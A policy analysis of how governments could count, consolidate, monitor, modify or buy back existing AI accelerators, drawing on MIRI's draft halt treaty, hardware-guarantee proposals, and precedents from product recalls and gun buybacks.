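In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. Reuters reported that American calls for location verification had prompted the regulator to ask whether Nvidia's products contained backdoors, hidden ways around their security. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

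Nvidia answered in August with a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch here is a way for someone other than the owner to disable a chip. David Reber, the company's security chief, argued that building one in would give hackers and hostile governments a target. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in the device the following year, and the plan failed.

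Supporters of tracking reply that a location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund explains that a backdoor gives hidden access, while a location check can be open and documented. That is a good answer to the charge of spying, and Nvidia has published its agent's source code, which helps owners check what the agent collects. But the group is wrong to say that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, because the bill only does not require them.

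A licence lock is harder to defend on these grounds. CNAS argues that licences need no secret monitoring or backdoor, which is true if their rules and code are public. But even then, the owner of a locked chip depends on someone else's permission to use it.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it would give whoever controls it leverage over other countries. A government that held the only key could shut down a foreign rival's data centres. At home, a ruler could use the same key against universities, companies or political opponents while exempting the state's own machines.

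Petrie proposes dividing the authority so that several independent parties must agree to issue a licence. This would make it harder for one government or a thief to misuse the key. It would also let one group block everyone else, depending on how many parties must agree. If two of three governments had to approve each licence, no single government could switch off the world's chips, but any two could do so together. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details of such a system.

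Attacks or accidents could also stop lawful work. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure would not immediately shut down a data centre. However, longer licences would make it slower to stop a dangerous training run.

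The dispute affects demand for old hardware too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether embedded controls would erode global trust in American technology. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. Nvidia's own use of tracking has weakened the claim about viability, but the concern about trust remains. A foreign buyer who fears that American controls could disable its chips could choose Huawei, or keep older Nvidia chips and refuse updates that would add such controls.

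## Registering, gathering and physically modifying existing AI chips

A government can supervise an old chip without relying on the chip's own electronics. It can find out who owns the chip, have it moved to a guarded building and send inspectors to check its use. An owner can refuse a firmware update, but an inspector with a warrant doesn't need the owner's consent. This approach could probably cover most accelerators, because a few companies own them, but small or hidden clusters would be much harder to find. It would also give a lot of power to whoever controls the guarded buildings.

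### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan of this kind is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its Executive Council, which could make new decisions only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the chip register and inspections.

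The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models are public, so the coalition couldn't stop people from running them, but it could stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They set the limit slightly below the computing used to train leading models in mid-2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

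Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, if the links between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked together on a job. An owner therefore couldn't avoid the limit by spreading a fast cluster across several buildings.

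Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The chips could reach the lower training threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think that training on 16 H100s for a realistic length of time probably poses little risk. They also chose the limit partly because smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Their draft would let the coalition lower the limit later, perhaps to eight.

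### A census from sales records

A census of accelerators would begin with the companies that make them. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and a few others would list the chips they had sold in recent years, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro would list the buyers of finished machines. Officials would then trace each batch through distributors to its current owner. Investigators would look into any chips that officials couldn't match to an owner.

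Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a census of existing AI chips to reach "very high coverage relatively easily". A small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips, and export rules already require them to keep records. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly small holdings, because a register is cheap and would make it easier to extend controls later.

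The optimism seems justified for the big owners, since public information alone links 78% of capacity to seven companies. The census would be less reliable for chips that have changed hands. A sales record shows where a chip first went, and owners haven't had to prove that they destroyed old ones. An owner who wanted to hide 500 chips could claim they had broken and gone to a scrapyard. The draft treaty would close this gap in future by counting a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction. It would also forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. But it can't supply missing records from earlier years.

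States could also cheat. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government might press companies to falsify their records, and that a census could hardly prove that no secret government data centre exists. The United States could compare a Chinese declaration with Nvidia's own records of lawful sales to China, but for Huawei's chips it would depend on a Chinese company. China would depend on American companies for most of its information about chips in the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors examine samples of the sales data rather than all of it, which would protect commercial secrets but leave more room for false entries.

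### Mandatory declaration

Owners would also have to declare their chips, which would let officials compare two independent lists. Under the draft, each member state would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. They would also have to stop anyone from splitting up a cluster to get below the limit.

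An appendix to the draft sets out a slower schedule for finding the clusters:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target for bringing it under monitoring |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 |

The treaty text therefore gives states 120 days to finish a search that the appendix expects to take two years for the smallest clusters. The early targets also assume that officials are already monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect, and that the monitored facilities are ready to receive chips.

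Most capacity would still come under monitoring early, because large sites hold most of it. Scher and colleagues project this from a statistical distribution fitted to data on AI supercomputers. The projection is probably least reliable for small clusters, which attract less public attention.

To encourage declarations, governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who moved them into monitored facilities. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repaired them in secret. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

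Experience with chemical weapons supports that suspicion. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. The inspectors later found evidence of chemicals and activities that the government had not declared.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed how well different kinds of evidence would reveal an undeclared data centre. The table gives their ratings for a site whose owner makes no effort to hide it.

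| Evidence | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No cooperation from the other state |
| Aerial images | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Cooperation from electricity companies |

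Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that becomes heat. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres but would have a row of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside it. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

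A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, which puts it among millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Investigators could mistake even a 10-megawatt data centre for a cryptocurrency mine, since both use power steadily day and night.

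The 10,000-chip limit for satellites is based on thin evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, rating satellites as somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents.

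Koopmanschap and Barten rate the three methods much lower if the owner hides the site. They judge that each would then only partly work at 100,000 H100-equivalents and would fail at 10,000. An owner might, for example, put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use would look normal, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every smelter.

Investigators could also use building permits, company documents, interviews and whistleblowers. A large secret project needs electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it, while a small one employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents. Scher and colleagues would add undercover operations in which police pose as buyers or sellers of chips. They think these would mainly catch private groups, because a police operation inside another country would violate its sovereignty.

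Production records put a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because nobody can hide more chips than are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that about a million would remain untraced implies that no hidden cluster could be much larger than a million H100-equivalents. The bound isn't strict, since a government could secretly take chips from a company that had already declared them. It also adds little reassurance, because a cluster of that size would use about a gigawatt, and physical evidence would probably expose it long before the accounting did. The greater danger is that someone could divide the same million chips among 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

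If the coalition tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and most of the searching would happen in the agreement's first years. But the draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, while satellites can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more, which is 625 times the limit. To find clusters between those sizes, foreign governments would depend on records, informants and the honesty of the local police. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

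### Moving chips into monitored facilities

Most chips would not need to move. The draft lets data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if the coalition can add cameras, seals and guards. The companies would still own the chips and could keep running existing AI models on them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a larger site, and their owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. The change would be harder for a hospital or company that keeps its own servers so that confidential data never leaves the building.

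Each state would have to keep the number of facilities low enough to monitor. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The receiving sites would need about one kilowatt of spare power capacity per H100, including cooling, or a gigawatt for a million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues accept that states might have to build more data-centre space, which would be very difficult within 120 days. A state could store the chips unplugged in the meantime, but their owners could not use them.

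Arms control offers some precedents. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But missiles and reactors mostly belonged to governments or heavily regulated companies. No state has tried to gather commercial computers from thousands of private owners, so the cost, the number of lawsuits and the rate of compliance are unknown.

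### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would first confirm that the registered chips were still present and that nobody had tampered with them. They could do this by checking a random sample. If they check a fraction *p* of the chips and *n* chips are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for testing new devices at the factory. Inspectors who checked 1% of registered chips would have a 95% chance of noticing if 300 were missing, but only a 15% chance if 16 were missing. Sampling would therefore probably reveal the theft of a large cluster but not of a few servers.

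Determining what the chips were doing would be harder. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange much more data when they train a large model than when they run a finished one. The coalition could therefore fit slow network cables that allow existing models to run but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare each job, and the coalition could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors still weren't confident, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

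The distinction between training and running models may not last, because researchers are finding ways to train over slower connections. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to confirm that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models in late 2026 are far more capable and do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so inspectors would have to pay more attention to what models are used for.

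Military data centres would be a particular problem. The draft proposes more automated monitoring for them and less access for foreign inspectors. This would let a state protect its secrets, but its rivals would have less reason to trust the result. Barnett describes switching chips off while rival inspectors watch as a last resort, because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

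### Sealed enclosures and added processors

A physical retrofit could replace some of the inspectors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used. They call the system FlexHEG. Building it into new chips would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also describe a version for existing hardware. It would work as follows:

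1. A technician replaces the server's network card with one that contains the guarantee processor.
2. The processor observes the data that passes between servers. It also reads parts of the AI chip's memory and repeats a small sample of the calculations, to check that the chip is doing the declared job.
3. Processors in different servers exchange encrypted records and add up the computing used. They can then sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the model itself.
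4. The enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. A simple version shows visible damage if someone opens it, while a stronger one erases the secret keys or destroys the chip with a surge of electricity.

The network card is a convenient place for the processor because data-centre companies can already fit cards from different manufacturers. However, the card doesn't carry data that chips exchange over direct links inside a server or rack. One of Nvidia's large racks connects 72 Blackwell GPUs like this, equivalent to about 180 H100s. The processor would have to check their work mainly by reading memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might be able to fake those readings. Nvidia's existing security functions also block outside devices from reading memory, so the company might have to change them.

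Cooling makes the enclosure difficult to build. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. Repairs are another problem, since someone could tamper with the chips whenever the enclosure is opened. If 1% of chips failed each year, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be about 8% for an enclosure with eight chips and about 51% for one with 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rest can keep running after a failure.

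The seal would also be unlikely to stop a government. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection, all of them security products rather than AI accelerators. They think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but don't know how much this would cost per device. The simple version might be enough for a treaty if inspectors returned regularly, because an attacker would have to open many enclosures without leaving a mark on any.

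Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. It could be deployed within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing machines; otherwise, everyone would have to wait for chip makers to build it into new models. When they wrote in April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use, but the complete system still had to be designed and built, then tested by people trying to break it.

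Scher and colleagues think that states could retrofit old chips in one to two years once the technology is ready and officials are tracking the chips. Aarne and Petrie hope only that owners would return "some fraction" of existing chips for modification. Both approaches require a technician to have physical access to the chips, so neither can help with chips that the census missed.

### Sales to many small buyers

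Every chip sold to a small buyer makes it harder to count and consolidate chips later. Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose this option altogether if sales to many small owners continued. Like Scher and colleagues, he is concerned with the number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total.

Buyers outside China, other than the seven large American companies, held about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that number could rise quickly. If it tripled in a year, as the world total did in 2025, they would hold about 10 million. Their holdings may grow more slowly because ownership has recently become more concentrated, but they could still double even if their share of the world total fell.

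Barnett thinks such a spread would be hard to reverse, and perhaps effectively irreversible if it goes far enough. He also expects no clear warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies. Governments could do this now, without a treaty or any new technology. But universities, start-ups and smaller countries would then depend even more on a few companies, most of them American.

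### Who would control the gathered chips

A census of AI chips would be fast, because ordering seven American companies to report theirs would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. Such concentrated ownership would also make it easy for the American government to decide who could use advanced AI.

Under consolidation, Amazon would keep running its own data centres with inspectors inside, but a university that gave up 100 H100s would lose physical possession of them, and whoever ran the new site could cut off its access without visiting the university. A ruler who wanted to deny AI to opponents could copy the register and the compulsory relocation of chips but leave out the foreign inspectors. The register would identify every private group with a useful cluster, and the ruler could keep their own data centres off it.

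Gathering chips would also create large clusters. Twenty separate groups of 500 H100-equivalents can't easily train a model together, but the same 10,000 chips in one building could if someone connected them with fast cables. The host state could seize the building. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice before a state withdraws, during which the coalition would try to ensure that the departing state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, but a government that had decided to cheat would be unlikely to give notice. Scher and colleagues accept that a state with existing chips might be able to break out quickly, but argue that rivals could more easily watch and disable chips that were all in known places.

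Scher and colleagues admit the risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue mainly that uncontrolled development carries a larger risk. Whether this is convincing depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is without a halt. They also propose narrow legal powers, public reporting and control shared between countries. Shared control would help protect the United States and China from each other, since either could veto the coalition's decisions. It would protect their citizens much less, because either government could deny a domestic opponent the use of a chip without the other's permission.

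Petrie and colleagues likewise admit that a worldwide FlexHEG system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule that the devices enforce. Alternatively, the devices could verify what a chip had done without being able to block it, which they say would give states no new coercive power. That is a fair defence of the devices, but it doesn't apply to a government that has already moved the chips into its own buildings. If the enclosures became secure enough, owners might be able to keep their chips on their own premises and still prove how they used them. Scher and colleagues would accept this instead of consolidation, but they don't think current chips are secure enough for it.

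## What product recalls get back

A government could pay owners to hand in old chips instead of guarding or modifying them. Product recalls are the best evidence of how many owners would agree. American companies typically get back or repair only about 6% of recalled goods already sold to consumers, but Samsung recovered more than 93% of its Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States. Premise four, that nobody can get the stock back, is therefore too strong when officials know who owns the chips and pay well for them. It is much more plausible for chips whose owners want to break the restriction, because a voluntary recall works only if owners are willing to give up the item.

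### How the denominator changes the completion rate

The completion rate of a recall is the share of recalled items that have been returned, repaired or destroyed. It depends heavily on which items count as complete, as Australia's recall of cars with dangerous Takata airbags shows. In March 2021 the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, announced that car makers had completed 99.9% of the recall, which covered about 3.06 million vehicles. But about 312,000 of them still had their old airbags. The ACCC counted these as complete because they had been written off, stolen or unregistered for more than two years, or because their owners were unreachable or never replied.

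| Vehicles counted as complete | Vehicles in the denominator | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or accepted without repair | All | 99.9% |
| Repaired | All | 90% |
| Repaired | All except written-off or stolen vehicles | 93% |
| Repaired | All except written-off, stolen or long-unregistered vehicles | 96% |

For road safety, 96% is probably the most useful figure, because a scrapped car no longer endangers its driver. A regulator of AI chips couldn't leave out stolen items so easily, because a stolen accelerator might be running in the kind of hidden cluster that the restriction aims to prevent.

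Completion rates can also understate how much of the danger a recall has removed. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of a parent who throws away a recalled fast-food toy. The danger is gone, but the toy counts as a failure because the parent never claimed the replacement. Chuck Samuels, a lawyer who spoke at a 2017 workshop on recalls, argued that regulators should measure completion against the number of products still in use instead of the number sold. That would raise the rate for cheap goods with short lives. It would make little difference for accelerators at present, since most of the stock is recent and nearly all of it probably still works.

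### Ordinary consumer goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods in the United States. According to its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), CPSC staff analysed 865 closed cases from 2013 to 2016. Companies nearly always offered a refund, repair or replacement, and they corrected about 65% of the products. That figure includes unsold goods in warehouses and shops, which are easy to retrieve. For products that consumers already had, the rate was only about 6%, though it rose slightly between 2015 and 2016.

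Even the 6% is uncertain, because the staff knew how many people had asked for a repair kit but not how many had fitted it. Nancy Cowles of Kids in Danger, an advocacy group, also pointed out that the least successful recalls were more likely to still be open, and so missing from the data. Her group later calculated a rate of 22% for children's products recalled in 2022, according to the Ohio broadcaster WHIO, but that figure may include unsold stock.

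People were more likely to respond if the product was expensive. The consumer rate rose from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those at $10,000 or more. It was 15% for products between $1,000 and $4,999, a range that includes the best gaming cards, but would have been about 33% without one unsuccessful recall of 1.6 million items.

Recalls did best when the company could contact nearly every buyer directly. About half of consumers responded to those recalls, compared with 6% when the company relied on a press release. Some of this difference probably comes from the products. Two of the most successful recalls, each covering about 200,000 units, were for personal emergency transmitters. The companies had their customers' contact details, but the customers also had an obvious reason to want a device that worked.

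### Takata airbags

Cars have official registers of owners, and their recalls are completed much more often. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report by the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as vehicles age, because they change hands and their owners stop visiting the maker's dealers.

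The largest of these recalls concerns Takata's airbag inflators, which can explode and throw metal fragments at occupants, and have killed 28 people in the United States. NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* counted 16.7 million unrepaired inflators in October 2018, out of about 50 million then under recall. The recall later grew to 67 million inflators, and Buretta (2020), in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, reported that car makers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them, or 75%, by December 2020. In 2026, about 4.8 million of more than 40 million vehicles still needed repairs, according to CARFAX vehicle-history data reported by the trade newsletter Dealership Guy. Some of the improvement came from owners scrapping old cars.

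The repairs were free, and car makers gradually added cash payments, loan cars and home visits. These offers reduced the inconvenience, which 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave as their main reason for not acting. Finding the owners was harder. Buretta, the recall's independent monitor, found that once 60% of the vehicles had been repaired, registration records were wrong for about half of the rest. When one car maker worked with an auction house and knew exactly where the vehicles were, it repaired about 90% of those with open recalls.

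Strong warnings to owners also seem to have raised repair rates. Ford told people with certain 2006 Ranger trucks not to drive them, and NHTSA reported that the repair rate rose from 6% to 82% in ten months. Australian states went further and could refuse to register unrepaired cars. In Australia, the share of recalled vehicles with new airbags rose from 69% in March 2019 to 90% two years later.

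The American recall of Takata airbags is still growing. Honda and Toyota added about 1.6 million vehicles in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk*, 2026). On 1 December, the trustee of a fund for Takata's victims asked American states to require the repairs for vehicle registration (EconoTimes, *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*, 2026).

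Takata went bankrupt in 2017. Its settlement with American prosecutors that year set aside $850 million for car makers, or $17 for each of the 50 million inflators they had dealt with by 2020, so the car makers presumably paid for most of the work themselves.

### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Note 7 in August 2016 and recalled it two weeks later because some batteries caught fire. By 27 September it had recovered 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). Some of the replacements also caught fire, so in October Samsung abandoned the model and recalled every unit. The wider American recall covered about 1.9 million phones. Owners could get a refund or a different phone, plus a credit of up to $100 if they stayed with Samsung. Airlines banned the Note 7 from flights.

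About a month later, Samsung had recovered nearly 85% of the American phones. It announced an update that would stop the battery charging beyond 60% and show a reminder whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on its screen. By 9 December it had recovered more than 93%, which left at most about 133,000 phones. Samsung (2016) then announced a second update that would prevent charging altogether.

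Samsung had reached 93% before it sent the second update, so the update can't explain that figure. The battery limit may have contributed to the rise from 85%, but fear of fire, the flight ban and the refunds also contributed. Samsung disabled the phones mainly to reach the last few owners. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon, the largest American carrier, did not plan to send the update. Verizon worried that some customers would have no other phone in an emergency, but it relented in January.

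Samsung said in January 2017 that 96% of about 3 million phones had been returned worldwide. It expected to lose more than $5 billion in profit, including lost sales and the cost of the recall.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

The American programme to remove Chinese telecom equipment is closer to an AI restriction, because the owners were not the ones in danger. The government feared that China could use Huawei and ZTE equipment to spy on American networks or disrupt them. Under a 2019 law, it reimburses carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment.

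Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers, but their approved costs came to $4.98 billion. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the agency could not borrow the missing $3.08 billion until March 2025. Carriers with up to two million customers then got full funding and a deadline of 8 May 2026.

These carriers had 126 projects in total. They had completed 13 by December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026)) and 53, or 42%, by June 2026. The FCC gave most of the other projects more time. The completion rate understates how much equipment had been removed, because a project counts only when the last piece is gone. Work went much faster once the money arrived, although carriers were still short of replacement equipment, workers and permits.

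By late May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the total approved costs. In September it repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Carriers with unfinished projects still had to file progress reports that month.

The FCC knew which carriers owned the equipment and offered to pay them, yet fewer than half the projects were complete more than five years after Congress first provided money. The delays came mainly from the funding shortfall and the difficulty of replacing equipment in working networks. There is little sign that carriers hid equipment to keep it, though in May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for one that had refused to let inspectors in.

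### Why owners return things

Four conditions help explain the differences between these recalls: a register of owners, a danger that owners fear, a replacement of equal value, and a way to make the old item useless. Their separate effects are hard to measure because companies usually combined several. The Note 7 recall had all four to some degree, with carriers' knowledge of most of their customers serving as the register. The telecom programme had a register and promised replacements, but it stalled when there was too little money to pay for them.

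| Condition | Data-centre accelerator | Gaming card | Old office PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of owners | Good for large companies, patchy for small owners and resold chips | Mostly absent, apart from warranty and software accounts | Good while an employer keeps an asset list, poor after resale |
| Danger the owner fears | None from the chip itself | None from the card itself | None beyond ordinary security flaws |
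| Replacement of equal value | Expensive, and unavailable if chip production stops | Affordable for each owner, but expensive across millions of cards | Cheap, and a newer PC would be an upgrade |
| Way to make it useless | Possible through firmware if the owner cooperates | Possible for online games, hard for offline AI work | Weak, since PCs without updates still start |

Large cloud companies would probably return their accelerators if a government ordered them to and paid a fair price. Nvidia and its distributors could also contact many smaller buyers directly, and CPSC's figure of about 50% is a reasonable rough guide to how many might respond. The actual share could be higher because businesses keep better records than households, or lower because nobody would be returning a chip for their own safety.

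A recall of gaming cards would probably have a lower rate than the 15% to 33% for consumer products in the same price range as the best cards. Those products were recalled for safety defects, whereas gaming cards work well. Cheaper cards would presumably have even lower rates. Offices might exchange many old PCs for new ones, but those PCs add so little to AI training that the exchange would hardly be worth the money.

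The largest difference between a product recall and an AI restriction is the owner's self-interest. Someone who replaces a Takata airbag protects themselves and their passengers, whereas a company that gives up an accelerator mainly protects other people and loses a machine it could have used or rented out. Each returned chip also makes the remaining ones scarcer and more valuable, so the incentive to keep one grows as the recall succeeds.

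Replacements don't solve this problem for the people it is most important to restrict. A telecom carrier wants a working network and can get one from Nokia or Ericsson, but someone who plans to train a forbidden model values the old chip because it has no controls, so an equally fast new chip with a lock is worth less to them.

A high completion rate could therefore be misleading. If owners returned 93% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 1.4 million would remain. Some would be in forgotten servers, but people with forbidden plans would hold a larger share of the remainder than of the original stock. A voluntary recall would still leave fewer chips to find, and penalties could persuade owners who were merely reluctant.

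### The cost of buying back a million accelerators

The table compares what a government would pay for one million used H100s with the $4.98 billion approved for the telecom programme. Prices vary with a chip's condition and the market, so the table assumes three prices, all below the H100's launch price of about $34,000.

| Assumed price per chip | Cost of one million | Multiple of the telecom programme |
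|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 billion | 2.0 |
| $15,000 | $15 billion | 3.0 |
| $25,000 | $25 billion | 5.0 |

A rich country could afford any of these sums, but owners would also weigh the offer against what their chips can earn. H100 rents reached $3.28 an hour in September 2026. At that rate, a chip that is busy 80% of the time earns about $23,000 a year before costs, or $15,000 in about eight months. Few owners would therefore sell for $15,000 unless they expected rents to fall or the government to ban private use. A ban on new chips would raise rents and make the buyback more expensive.

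Giving each owner a new controlled chip instead of cash would cost about $30 billion at $30,000 per chip, and factories would have to keep making them.

A government could also repeat the telecom programme's mistake of starting with too little money. The programme's first $1.9 billion covered 38% of approved costs. Funding the same share of a $15 billion buyback would pay for about 380,000 chips and leave 620,000 with their owners until lawmakers funded the rest.

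## What compulsory surrender and confiscation get back

Governments that threaten punishment can recover nearly all banned items if they already know who owns them. New Zealand's police collected or otherwise accounted for 95% of the military-style guns in their records. Without such records, governments seem to have recovered between 25% and 70% of the banned items, and often nobody can estimate the share. Harsh penalties don't seem to have made up for missing records. Premise four, that nobody can get the stock back, is therefore false for accelerators with known owners, but much closer to the truth for household computers and for chips that have changed hands in secret.

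### Gun buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia banned self-loading rifles and shotguns, and pump-action shotguns. In most states, owners had 12 months to hand in their guns for payment, and anyone who kept one afterwards risked prison. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun.

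State officials' estimates added up to about 1.5 million banned guns, which would make the recovery rate 43%. But some states had no system for registering guns, and the officials admitted that some estimates were uncertain. The government also commissioned a survey, which indicated that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun. It considered the survey unreliable because the new law was still unfamiliar. The government never set a target, so the auditors found it difficult to judge how well the scheme had worked.

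Australia's gun buyback had enough money, unlike the American telecom programme. A temporary rise in a health levy was meant to raise about A$500 million, more than owners claimed in compensation. The states also agreed on a common price list, so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. Countries that bought back chips would need a similar agreement on prices.

People also used the scheme to hand in weapons that were already illegal before 1996, including machine guns and rocket launchers. Federal officials wrongly told the states that the national government could pay for these, and parliament had to change the law. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. These payments were embarrassing, but they suggest that some people who ignored an earlier ban will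 surrender what they have if they can do so safely and are paid. A government could make the same offer for smuggled accelerators, though this would reward smugglers, and people would probably hand in many broken cards.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, after attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. Owners had until 20 December to hand in their guns for payment. After that, anyone who still had one could face up to five years in prison. Police held 605 local collection events. By February 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). Police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation and up to NZ$35 million in administrative costs, nearly twice what had been budgeted for administration.

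Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was. Police assumed that the ban covered between 5% and 20% of the country's roughly 1.2 million guns, which gave an estimate of about 55,000 to 240,000. The lowest estimates must be wrong, because owners handed in more guns than that. If the highest estimate is right, police recovered 26% of the banned guns. A gun owners' council used the high end of the range in Scoop's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, which says police recovered "as little as a quarter" of the guns.

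Police did have records of one type of gun, military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences. The records listed up to 15,037 of these guns. Owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through official processes, such as applications to keep a gun for a permitted purpose. Together, these made up 95% of the listed guns. Police were still checking the other 817, some of which may have been errors in the records.

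About 51,000 unrecorded guns were recovered out of as many as 225,000, a rate as low as 23%. The same ban and buyback applied to recorded and unrecorded guns, so the records could explain much of the difference. However, people with the special endorsement may also have been more inclined to obey, and police telephoned them directly.

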